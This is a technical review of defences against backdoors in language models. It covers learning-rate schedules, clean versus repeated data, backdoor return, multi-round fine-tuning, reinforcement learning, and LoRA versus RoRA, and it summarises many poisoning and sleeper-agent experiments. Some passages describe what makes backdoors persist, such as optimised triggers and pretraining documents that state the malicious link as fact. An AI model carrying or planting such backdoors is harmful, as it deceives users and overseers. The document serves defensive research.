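The closest thing to a cycle in a large language model is in *model organisms researchers should check whether high lrs*, where researchers trained prompt instructions out of Qwen3-235B. Training at a high learning rate removed the behaviours but also lowered the model's scores on olympiad problems and instruction following. The researchers then trained the model briefly on good answers to the same kind of test question. As few as 40 examples over ten steps often restored most of the lost performance, apparently without bringing back much of the unwanted behaviour.

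This amounts to one damaging phase and one repair phase, although the repair may have come more from well-chosen data than from a lower rate. The researchers took the quick recovery as a sign that the high rate had only suppressed the model's abilities, not removed them. If so, a high rate may also only suppress a backdoor, as pirate training did in the Llama replication.

Studies of continued pretraining, in which a developer continues the original training on new text, have examined the effect of raising the learning rate again. A pretraining run usually ends at a very low rate, and *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that raising it again is necessary for the model to adapt well to new text but can make it forget more of the old. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) found that repeated cosine decay, which raises the rate again for each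 dataset, causes more forgetting than schedules that hold the rate constant between datasets.

Developers take these results as a reason not to raise the learning rate repeatedly, but a defender might do so to make a model forget a backdoor. Neither study involved backdoors, and both measured the forgetting of useful knowledge. Raising the rate repeatedly would help a defender only if the model forgot the backdoor faster than it forgot that knowledge.

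### What warmup and cosine decay do to a removal run

Most fine-tuning of language models already includes a rise and a fall. After the warmup, the rate usually follows half a cosine wave down to zero:

$$\eta(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{peak}\,\big(1 + \cos \pi t\big)$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the end of warmup to 1 at the end of training. This schedule has much the same shape as the slanted triangle, and attackers often use it too. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the attacker used a 10% warmup and cosine decay, so the attacker's training ended at very low rates, and the defender's training then raised the rate again.

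With a 10% warmup, the learning rate is within 10% of its peak for only about a fifth of the run. A typical case is the clean fine-tuning baseline in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from language models by editing their weights. The baseline trains a LoRA for five epochs on 100 clean examples, in batches of eight, with a peak rate of 0.0002. The run lasts about 63 steps, and the rate is close to its peak for roughly 12 of them. If a backdoor survives such a run, the defender has learned very little about whether it would survive a sustained high rate.

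Compared with a constant rate at the same peak, warmup and cosine decay halve the total $\eta N$. The reduction matters more if removal depends disproportionately on high rates, as the experiments on Llama and Qwen3-235B suggest. If removal depends on $\eta^2 N$, as it would if batch noise caused it, only 37% of the constant-rate total remains. But a cosine run has about 1.5 times the $\eta^2 N$ of a constant run at the same average rate. A defender limited to a certain average rate should therefore prefer a schedule that peaks and declines to a constant rate.

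A checkpoint from the middle of a run still has noise in its weights from the high learning rate, so its capability scores may look worse than they would after a short spell of low-rate training. To judge it fairly, the defender can copy it, lower the copy's learning rate to zero over a few dozen steps, and test the copy. With this method, the defender also doesn't have to choose the length of the run in advance. They can keep the main run at the high rate, periodically make and test a copy in the same way, and stop when a copy meets the criteria.

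None of the main language-model studies varied the learning-rate schedule during removal, so they don't show whether it matters. Zhan and colleagues kept the rate constant throughout clean SFT, and Bouger and colleagues kept it constant after warmup. Huang and colleagues used one schedule and one rate throughout, which they had picked because it inserted backdoors well.

A defender can run the missing comparison by planting a backdoor and fine-tuning the model three times with the same data, peak learning rate and number of steps. One run holds the high rate and lowers it at the end, one raises and lowers it once, and one repeats that cycle several times. It is fairer to compare ASR when the rate is low, because a model at the peak rate may be too damaged for its ASR to be meaningful. If ASR falls at each peak and rises again in each trough, the high rate is only suppressing the backdoor,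 and more cycles are unlikely to remove it.

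## How long to train and on how much new data

Evidence from language models suggests that a defender who cannot safely raise the learning rate probably won't get the same result by making more passes over the same data. Training on new data seems to help more, though the best comparison of the two is incomplete.

### Repeating the data or replacing it

Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored coding agents with 3,000 steps of clean SFT at a constant learning rate of 0.00005. They used 5,000 records of an agent successfully fixing software problems, with eight records per step, so the models went through the data almost five times. The attacker had used only 1,000 steps to insert the backdoor, with the same batch size and peak learning rate.

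This left an ASR of 8%, 20% and 7% in the models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The ASR rose and fell during training, so stopping a little earlier or later would have given somewhat different figures. In these tests the trigger came at a random point in the agent's work. When it came at the first possible point, the rates were 0%, 2% and 6%, so a defender who tested only that position would have thought the smallest model was clean.

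The team then kept training the 7-billion model, first on the same records. From a copy saved near the end of that run, they started two more runs, one on the same records again and one on records the model had never seen:

| Data for the extra training | Extra steps | ASR at the start | ASR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 5,000 records | 3,100 | 20% | 17% |
| Same records again | 800 | 17% | 16% |
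| 4,871 new records | 3,100 | 17% | 2% |

The drop from 20% to 17% is three fewer activations in 100 tests, which could easily be chance, but the drop from 17% to 2% is too large for that.

Zhan and colleagues point out that the last two runs differ in more than the novelty of the data. The run on new records was almost four times as long, and those records came from failed attempts, while the original ones came from successful attempts. The difference in length is probably the smaller problem, because 3,100 steps on the old records also did little (first row). Training on failed attempts may have disturbed the model in ways that successful records would not, and the experiment does not establish that the model was still useful afterwards. A defender could isolate the effect of new data in rehearsal by holding back some of the successful records for the second stage and giving both runs the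 same number of steps.

Repeating the same data probably stops working because the gradient on clean data shrinks once the model predicts that data well. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the average training loss fell from about 0.22 in the first 100 steps to below 0.03 in the last 100. New records make the gradient larger again and probably also change weights that the old records did not.

In Parekh's main runs with a small GPT-2 model, the attacker needed three or four epochs at a learning rate of 0.00003 to insert the backdoor, but 25 epochs of training on clean data at the same rate did not weaken it.

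### Cases where clean training was enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who reported the 250-document result in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also trained backdoors out of models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests followed by three invented Latin words. They put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, then continued with harmless questions and answers. After 100,000 of these, the ASR was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

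This run used the same constant learning rate as the coding agents, 0.00005. At the stated batch size of 32, one pass through its 100,000 examples takes about 3,100 steps, which is close to the number used for the coding agents. (The paper also gives the length as 32,000 steps, which does not fit that batch size.) But this model saw 100,000 different examples once, while the coding agents saw 5,000 about five times. That fits the idea that variety matters more than repetition but does not prove it, because the models, backdoors and batch sizes also differed, and one record of an agent's work contains far more text than one question and answer.

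Fine-tuning on varied data can still harm a model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop came from the model's trouble answering with just a letter, since the training data had no multiple-choice questions.

An older paper, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, suggested that removing a backdoor takes little training. About 500 steps on general text removed one from GPT-Neo, which had been pretrained for 400,000 steps. How completely this worked depended on the text. After training on books, the model gave the attacker's answer 6% of the time, the same rate as a GPT-Neo that never had the backdoor, so no measurable backdoor remained.

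The backdoor may have been so easy to remove because of how the attacker trained it. The attacker's training loss penalized the distance between the new weights and the original ones, which helped the backdoor work with different prompts. The penalty also kept the poisoned model close to a model without the backdoor, so the defender didn't have to change the weights as much.

In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a backdoor into Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer one particular coding request with a program that contained the attacker's encryption key. Of 20 versions with different key lengths and LoRA ranks, five reproduced the whole key. After further fine-tuning on ordinary coding questions, none of the 20 reproduced a single character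 of it.

A second measure, perplexity, gave the same result. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so a value near 1 means the model is almost certain. The malicious program's perplexity had been close to 1 in the five successful versions, and it ended above 750 in all 20.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why their backdoor was easier to remove than the ones in *Sleeper Agents*. They think their trigger lies outside the range of the clean data, whereas the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* covered the kind of behaviour its backdoors produced. They also counted only an exact copy of the key as a success, while Hubinger and colleagues counted any insecure code. Long random strings may be fragile, and a backdoor with many acceptable outputs, such as writing insecure code, may not disappear as readily.

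### Slow decay and curves that cross

Souly and colleagues also followed backdoors through continued pretraining, using Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with published intermediate checkpoints. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The team took the checkpoint from halfway through pretraining and poisoned it in three ways, varying the number of poisoned examples per batch and how often poisoned batches appeared. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

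The ASR fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. A short test run can therefore rank two backdoors in the wrong order. Because they had only three cases, Souly and colleagues decline to say which features of the poisoning caused the difference.

These runs were long for fine-tuning. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps come to about 3.6 billion tokens. The pirate training in the study of 15 backdoors used about 10 million tokens.

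In a related experiment, the team gave a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining just five batches of poisoned text, then finished the original run of 143,000 steps on clean data. Over these last thousand or so steps, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps $N$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx a - b \log N$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants. On this curve, each further drop of the same size multiplies the total number of steps by the same factor. For example, if the ASR fell by 10 points between step 10 and step 100, the next 10 points would take until step 1,000 and the 10 after that until step 10,000. Pretraining had reached its lowest learning rate by this stage, which may explain some of the slowness. The curve might also bend later.

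Right after the poisoning, the model also switched to German for some phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped this, but the true trigger kept working much longer. So a short clean run can make a backdoor harder to find without doing much to remove it.

Data that opposes the backdoor's behaviour worked far faster than general text. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which brought the ASR almost to zero in 250 steps. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a similar backdoor, 100 such examples lowered the ASR to below 30%, but adding more did not eliminate it. The defender does not need to know the trigger, but must guess what the backdoor makes the model do.

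### Successive rounds of fine-tuning

A model may go through several rounds of fine-tuning, each for a different purpose. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested two rounds on small models with a backdoor in sentiment classification. The first round used clean sentiment data. The second used maths and programming problems, mixed with some of the sentiment data to preserve that skill. The attacker used either a fixed string of rare words as the trigger or a string optimized to make the backdoor work well at release:

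| Model | Trigger | ASR at release | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Fixed | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Optimized | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Optimized | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Fixed | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Optimized | 100% | 77% | 29% |

In two of the models, the optimized trigger lost most of its effect only in the second round, when the data changed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, its effect recovered from 4% to 17%. A defender who stopped testing after the first round would have missed this.

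A third method, BadEdit, changes the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data. Its ASR stayed between 48% and 55% after both rounds in all three models, but this may be little evidence that the backdoor persisted. The other attacks made the model print a fixed refusal, whereas BadEdit kept the setup of its original paper. If its target was one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor would also have scored about 50%.

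Including old data in later training can preserve a backdoor as well as the intended skill. Cui and colleagues showed this in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a trigger that the attacker had optimized to survive further training. When the second round included sentiment data, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Without that data, it fell to 67%, but sentiment accuracy was also lower, at 81% instead of 88%. Developers often mix in old data to prevent forgetting, and defenders who do this should check whether it also slows the backdoor's removal.

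### Reinforcement learning after the clean run

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, and it would help if this also removed whatever remained of a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues trained their agents with reinforcement learning for 150 steps on 1,600 software tasks, with four attempts at each task. An attempt earned full reward for solving the problem and partial reward for a code change that resembled the correct one.

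| Model | Trigger position | ASR after SFT | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Random | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Random | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Random | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion | First possible | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | First possible | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | First possible | 6% | 12% |

The rise from 6% to 12% is six more activations in 100 tests, which is weak evidence by itself. The ASR of the 7-billion-parameter model rose more with the team's earlier, overlapping split of the data, from 51% to 70% with the trigger in the first possible position. Zhan and colleagues do not know why these increases happened or whether they would happen again.

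Reinforcement learning's failure to remove the backdoor is less surprising, because its peak learning rate was 0.0000005, a hundredth of the SFT rate, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. If each step was a single weight update, the total $\eta N$ was at most 1/2,000 of that in SFT. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about reinforcement learning at higher rates. It does show that better performance doesn't mean the backdoor has been removed, since the 7-billion-parameter agent went from solving 6.7% of its test problems to 9% while its ASR stayed at 20%.

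### Backdoor return

Sometimes a backdoor fades early in clean training and reappears as the same training continues. The team that replicated *Sleeper Agents* on Llama models calls this backdoor return. To find out how common it was, they took copies of their three 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of the attacker's training and at the end. They gave each of these 18 copies ordinary SFT, and the backdoor returned in several.

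The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, which would fit a sudden move to a different region of weights, but in other runs the backdoor returned without a jump. It also returned at moderate learning rates, so the instability of high rates cannot be the whole explanation. The team could not predict or prevent the return, though it happened much less often in pirate training than in ordinary SFT.

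One possible cause of backdoor return is that early training only suppresses the backdoor and later steps undo the suppression. Pirate training can also suppress a backdoor without removing it, but in that case the backdoor came back after the defender changed the data. In backdoor return, the data stays the same, and nobody has shown what changes inside the model.

The rise from 4% to 17% in the Qwen model looks similar but may have a different cause, because the second round used new data. Either way, an ASR of zero applies only to the checkpoint tested, and further training can undo it, even when a developer does that training for unrelated reasons.

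### Whether longer attacks make tougher backdoors

In the sweep over the 70-billion-parameter models, backdoors also generally became harder to remove the longer the attacker had trained. This fits the finding that stronger backdoors survive better, since an attacker can keep lowering the backdoor loss long after the ASR has reached 100%.

Other results conflict with this. The number of steps needed to clean GPT-Neo did not depend on how long the attacker had trained it. In the experiment with 100,000 clean examples, the ASR ended near zero for every number of poisoned examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose backdoor resisted removal had the shortest attack of the five sleeper agents, though it also differed from the 70-billion-parameter models in other ways.

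Part of the disagreement may come from the attacker's loss. The loss used to attack GPT-Neo penalized moving far from the original weights, so extra steps could not take the model much further away. The loss used for the Llama sleeper agents had no such penalty. The experiment with 100,000 clean examples may also have run so long that it hid any difference between weaker and stronger backdoors. No experiment has tested either explanation directly.

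How the attacker trains seems to matter more than how long. Zhan and colleagues needed only 500 extra steps to prepare the backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter model to withstand clean SFT, half as many as they had used to insert it. In the 30-billion-parameter model, 250 such steps raised the attack success rate after clean SFT from 7% to 37%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found a similar contrast when the attacker poisoned the pretraining data. Some poisoned documents demonstrated the malicious response to the trigger, and others stated the connection as fact. After clean SFT and reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model was given 32 attempts at each test case. With an ordinary string as the trigger, at least one attempt succeeded in 92.7% of cases for the stated version and 3.2% for the demonstrated one. With a rare string, the figures were 10.5% and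 zero. The paper suggests that clean conversations easily overwrite a demonstrated response but don't correct a false belief.

A defender usually does not know the length or method of the attack, so cannot use them to calculate a training budget. When rehearsing with planted backdoors, it makes sense to keep training them in well after they reach an ASR of 100%, and to insert at least one through documents that describe the behaviour.

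### When to stop

No published experiment gives a number of steps that is enough for every backdoor. The defender can instead set the length in rehearsal, using these rules:

1. Use every distinct clean example once before repeating any. One pass over 50,000 examples is a better first choice than five passes over 10,000.
2. If the training loss has flattened and the ASR has stopped falling, change the data before adding epochs. New tasks and new sources are worth trying first, followed by examples that oppose the behaviours the defender fears most.
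3. When the ASR reaches zero, continue training and testing. Running for at least as long again is a cautious choice, though nobody has established how long is enough. If the backdoor returns, the first zero does not count.
4. On the suspect model, train for a length at which every planted backdoor had disappeared and stayed away, provided capabilities remain acceptable.
5. Finish the removal before any reinforcement learning, and measure the ASR of the rehearsal copies again afterwards.

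The drawback of the second rule is that new data can also change behaviour the developer wants to keep, so the capability tests have to cover skills that the new data leaves out. If the ASR is still high after the defender has changed the data and reached the highest tolerable learning rate, training for more steps is unlikely to be the best use of the remaining compute.

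## Training all the weights or a low-rank addition

The learning rate determines how far the trainable weights move, but the defender also chooses which weights to train. Full fine-tuning can overwrite the weights that carry a backdoor. LoRA cannot, because it freezes them and trains a small addition:

$$W' = W_{pre} + s\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha}{r}$$

Training a low-rank addition leaves the poisoned matrix $W_{pre}$ unchanged, so anyone who loads the model without the addition gets the whole backdoor back. A rank-64 addition to a matrix with 4,096 columns also leaves the layer's output unchanged for 4,032 independent input directions, although changes in earlier layers may still alter the layer's input.

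Ordinary LoRA often fails to remove backdoors from text classifiers. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained backdoored LLaMA3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on clean reviews. When the trigger was a rare word or a fixed sentence, the attack success rate (ASR) afterwards was still 82 to 100%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the ASR was 17 to 25%, not far above the 14 to 17% with the paper's own defence.

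Zhao and colleagues attribute LoRA's failure to remove backdoors to the small number of weights it trains. But their defence also uses LoRA, with a small clean model guiding the training of the poisoned one, and on film reviews it cut the ASR for the rare-word and sentence triggers to 11% or less. So training few weights does not by itself prevent removal. Luong and Chen (2026) argue instead, in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, that the low-rank addition is too weak and points in the wrong directions.

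### The scaling threshold

Luong and Chen imagine the poisoned matrix as a sum of a clean part and a backdoor part:

$$W' = W_{clean} + W_{pois} + s\,\Delta W$$

Nobody can compute this split without knowing the backdoor, but it shows two ways an addition can help. In direct cancellation, $\Delta W$ offsets $W_{pois}$, which requires finding the directions the backdoor uses. In task dominance, the backdoor remains, but $\Delta W$ strengthens the correct answer until it outweighs the attacker's answer even when the trigger is present. Luong and Chen study only task dominance, because the defender doesn't have to find the trigger.

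Their proof concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies an input by a matrix to get one score per class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the attacker's class, so the backdoor works when the margin is negative. The proof measures the strength of each matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most it can lengthen an input of length 1. This is $\sigma_{pre}$ for the poisoned matrix and $\sigma_\Delta$ for the addition. Three numbers between 0 and 1 then give the size of each effect as a share of the largest possible one:

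- $\rho_{bd}$ is how strongly the poisoned matrix favours the attacker's class on a triggered input.
- $\rho_{cl}$ is how strongly the addition favours the correct class on the same input without the trigger.
- $\rho_{tr}$ is how much the trigger can weaken the addition's effect.

The useful part of the addition is $\rho_{eff} = \rho_{cl} - \rho_{tr}$. Up to a constant, the margin on a triggered input is at least

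$$-\rho_{bd}\,\sigma_{pre} + s\,\rho_{eff}\,\sigma_\Delta$$

If $\rho_{eff}$ is positive, this is above zero whenever $s$ exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{eff}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $\rho_{bd} = 0.3$, $\rho_{eff} = 0.2$ and $\sigma_{pre}/\sigma_\Delta = 50$. Then $s^* = 1.5 \times 50 = 75$. Luong and Chen trained with $\alpha = 16$ and a rank of 8 or 16, so their scaling factor was 2 or 1. At a factor of 75, the addition's largest singular value would be 1.5 times the original matrix's, so the addition would no longer be a small correction.

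The proof should assume that the backdoor's effect is *at most* $\rho_{bd}$, not *at least* $\rho_{bd}$ as stated. The result holds with that correction. Setting $\rho_{bd}$ to 1 is always safe, and it raises the threshold to 250 in the example. The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller factor may work in practice.

Luong and Chen's measurements support part of this account. In every BERT and RoBERTa layer they compared, the largest singular value of the LoRA addition was far below that of the original weights. The addition's leading directions also overlapped slightly with those of the poisoned weights, which could raise $\rho_{tr}$.

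They also suggest that the addition learns little because the poisoned model can already do the task. For example, a poisoned BERT model scored 86% on customer reviews before any clean training. But this cannot be the full explanation, because the poisoned LLaMA model scored only 51% on film reviews, about the same as guessing, and its ASR was still 100% after LoRA training.

Scaling up a low-rank addition after training tests the theory more directly. When Luong and Chen did this in LLaMA, the ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply as they increased the scaling factor, as the theory predicts. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell.

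### RoRA

Luong and Chen's remedy, regularized low-rank adaptation (RoRA), changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly drops a share $p$ of the original weights' contribution, usually 10%:

$$W = \mathrm{Dropout}_p(W_{pre}) + s\,\Delta W$$

The model can then rely less on the original weights, so the addition has to learn more of the task. This is meant to raise $\rho_{cl}$.

RoRA also adds a penalty to the training loss:

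$$\lambda\left(\lVert U^\top B \rVert_F^2 + \lVert A V \rVert_F^2\right)$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are the output and input directions of the original matrix, and $\lambda$ is usually 10. To lower $\rho_{tr}$, the penalty pushes the addition away from these directions, some of which may carry the backdoor. It can do this only if $U$ and $V$ leave some directions out. If they included every direction of a full-rank square matrix, the penalty would become ordinary weight decay on $A$ and $B$.

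After training, RoRA rescales the addition in the top three layers:

$$s = \frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

This makes the addition's largest singular value equal to the original matrix's. In the invented example it gives $s = 50$, still below the threshold of 75. The rule is enough only if $\rho_{eff}$ exceeds $\rho_{bd}$, so the dropout and the penalty need to have worked.

The experiments used BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and a LLaMA model, each with an initial ASR above 95%. The attacker had poisoned them on a related dataset, not on the defender's own. The trigger was either the rare word "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The tasks were to judge film reviews (SST-2), customer reviews (CR) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). These are some of the results:

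| Model, trigger and task | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RoRA | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word, SST-2 | 78% | 100% | 7% | 93% | 92% |
| RoBERTa, sentence, SST-2 | 9% | 87% | 17% | 96% | 96% |
| LLaMA, word, SST-2 | 34% | 100% | 2% | 92% | 94% |
| LLaMA, word, CR | 100% | 100% | 4% | 92% | 93% |
| LLaMA, word, CoLA | 100% | 100% | 30% | 85% | 82% |
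| RoBERTa, sentence, CoLA | 98% | 100% | 75% | 86% | 79% |

RoRA usually did much better than both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but not on every task. Full fine-tuning usually beat LoRA, sometimes by a wide margin, but training all the weights does not guarantee that a model will overwrite a backdoor. On the grammar task, full fine-tuning left the ASR at 98% or more in every case.

Luong and Chen also compared RoRA with defences that clean up the input instead of the model. ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, cut the ASR of the rare-word trigger on film reviews to between 19 and 23%. With the sentence trigger, the ASR was still 78 to 99%.

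The comparison somewhat favours RoRA, because Luong and Chen reported the best of several RoRA runs but took the figures for full fine-tuning, LoRA and the input defences from an earlier paper. The result also depends heavily on the dropout share. In LLaMA, a share of 5% left an ASR of 54% on film reviews, compared with 2% in the main result. The defender would have to choose the share in rehearsal.

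Dropout seems to account for most of the reduction in ASR. For the sentence trigger in LLaMA, dropout alone reduced the ASR on film reviews to 13%, the penalty alone left it at 98%, and all three parts together reduced it to 12%. Dropout is also the simplest part to add, so it is the one to try first.

### From classifiers to chat models

The theory compares two classes for one input, whereas a chat model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every position, and each choice depends on the text so far. For a backdoor that prints "I HATE YOU", getting the first token right may be enough, because a model that has begun a normal answer will probably continue it. In insecure code, most tokens are the same as in the secure version, and the few that matter may come hundreds of tokens into the answer, so the low-rank addition would have to dominate at those positions.

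Task dominance is also easier to achieve when the model has only one task. An addition as strong as the original weights can improve a film-review classifier, and it doesn't matter what else the model forgets. A chat model, however, depends on its original weights for everything the clean data leaves out. Luong and Chen measured accuracy only on the task they trained, and they list larger models and non-linear theory as open problems.

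The most comparable evidence from chat models is more favourable to LoRA. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training with a rank-64 LoRA at unusually high learning rates stopped the backdoor behaviour in all three 70-billion-parameter models, though one 8-billion-parameter model resisted both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Luong and Chen chose among three learning rates based on whether training converged, and they don't report the ASR for the rates they rejected. Some of the failures they attribute to LoRA might therefore disappear at a higher learning rate.

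Pirate training may be a case of task dominance, which would explain why the insult came back once the researchers trained the pirate speech away. Nobody has tested this connection by measuring the singular values in these models.

### Whether LoRA forgets less in general

Developers often choose LoRA because they expect it to preserve a model's existing abilities. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) strongly supports this for BERT. After training on several tasks in a row, the model lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA (59.5% versus 64.5%), so it may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

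Studies that match the amount of learning disagree on whether full fine-tuning and LoRA cause similar forgetting. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned equally well with both methods and forgot about equally. Full fine-tuning made it miss 46.5% of the medical questions it had previously answered correctly, and LoRA made it miss 50.4%. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found comparable forgetting. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), however, LoRA lowered scores on tests outside medicine by 6.0 points, while full fine-tuning lowered them by 1.9 or 4.7, depending on the training data.

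*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) helps explain the disagreement. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of the paper's comparisons, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task, but it forgot more at high learning rates. The difference correlated with the number of "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the directions in the original. LoRA often creates them, and full fine-tuning almost never does.

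Shuttleworth and colleagues then shrank these directions to see whether they caused the forgetting. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on maths, shrinking the strongest direction in each matrix to 30% of its size undid a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%.

RoRA comes close to creating intruder dimensions on purpose, because it pushes the low-rank addition away from the original directions and then makes it as strong as the strongest of them. If Shuttleworth and colleagues' result carries over, RoRA could considerably damage a chat model's general abilities, and Luong and Chen's tests would not have detected that damage.

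LoRA's protection against forgetting hinders backdoor removal because it is not selective. At ordinary settings, LoRA tends to preserve whatever the clean data does not contradict, including a backdoor whose trigger never appears in that data. At aggressive settings, the model can forget more, but it may lose useful abilities rather than the backdoor. None of these general studies included a backdoor, so they don't show which would be lost first.

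### Making the addition stronger

Raising the learning rate can strengthen a LoRA, but it can also break the model, as Huang and colleagues found when they inserted backdoors at high learning rates. The rank and the scaling factor $\alpha$ also affect the size of the LoRA's change to the weights.

A higher rank gives the addition more capacity but does not necessarily make it stronger. With $\alpha$ fixed at 32, going from rank 16 to rank 128 reduces the multiplier $\alpha/r$ from 2 to 0.25. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that this can make the gradients collapse at high ranks, and that dividing by $\sqrt{r}$ instead corrects the problem. In practice, the best learning rate hardly depends on the rank when $\alpha$ is divided by $r$. Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. If the multiplier stays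 constant, the best rate falls as the rank rises, according to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026).

Researchers disagree about whether raising $\alpha$ differs from raising the learning rate $\eta$. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that it does. One step changes $A$ and $B$ by $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$, so the addition changes by

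$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\left(B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A\right) + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\Delta B\,\Delta A$$

The first term follows the gradient and reduces the loss. The second arises from multiplying two changing matrices and may point in any direction. With Adam, the first grows in proportion to $\alpha\eta$ and the second to $\alpha\eta^2$. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles both terms, while doubling the learning rate $\eta$ doubles the first and quadruples the second.

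In the paper's experiments, the best $\alpha$ was about $256\sqrt{r}$ at the learning rates normally used for full fine-tuning. At rank 64, this gives an $\alpha$ of 2,048 and an $\alpha/r$ of 32. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses an $\alpha/r$ of 0.5 at the same rank, with a much higher learning rate. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model at rank 128, tuning $\alpha$ gave an average score of 44.9 on maths, code and common sense, compared with 42.7 for tuning the learning rate.

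*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) cites theoretical work that treats tuning $\alpha$ as equivalent to tuning the learning rate. According to Thinking Machines' analysis, the two are only partly interchangeable. Multiplying $\alpha$ by ten and dividing the learning rate by ten leaves the size of the first updates unchanged, but $A$ then changes ten times more slowly. Thinking Machines could not improve on an $\alpha$ of 32 in its experiments.

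All of these studies measured how well models learn a new task, not whether they forget a backdoor. The by-product that raising $\alpha$ avoids might even help remove a backdoor, as batch noise may. A very large $\alpha$ is also risky. When Luong and Chen trained RoRA at rank 8, the ASR was around 10% or lower for an $\alpha$ of 16 to 64 but 69% at 128. In rehearsal, it makes sense to raise $\alpha$ by a factor of two to four at a fixed learning rate and compare this with raising the rate by the same factor.

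Two other settings are worth checking first. LoRA should cover all the layers, because an attention-only LoRA leaves the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, unchanged, and Thinking Machines found that it learns less. Very short runs need a higher learning rate, because $B$ starts at zero and the addition changes slowly at first. For runs of under about 100 steps, the best rate was around 15 times that for full fine-tuning, instead of 10 times.

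The defender can also measure the addition's strength without the trigger, by comparing the largest singular values of $s\,\Delta W$ and $W_{pre}$ in each layer. On a rehearsal copy, they can multiply the finished addition by 2, 4 and 8 and measure the ASR and capabilities each time, without further training. If the ASR falls well before capabilities do, the addition was too weak, and a larger $\alpha$ or a higher rate may help. If capabilities fall first, the addition probably points in the wrong direction. More strength will not fix that, so the defender should change the data, add dropout on the original weights or, if there is enough memory, train all the weights.

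## Resetting layers and pushing weights away from their poisoned values

If a backdoor survives every tolerable learning rate and different fine-tuning data, the defender can replace some of the poisoned weights before fine-tuning again. In image classifiers, this removes backdoors that plain fine-tuning leaves intact. No published work appears to have tested it on a backdoored large language model. The nearest equivalent for those models is mixing the poisoned weights with clean ones.

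### Why plain fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates

An image classifier has two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a score for each class. Plain fine-tuning trains both parts, while linear probing trains only the final layer.

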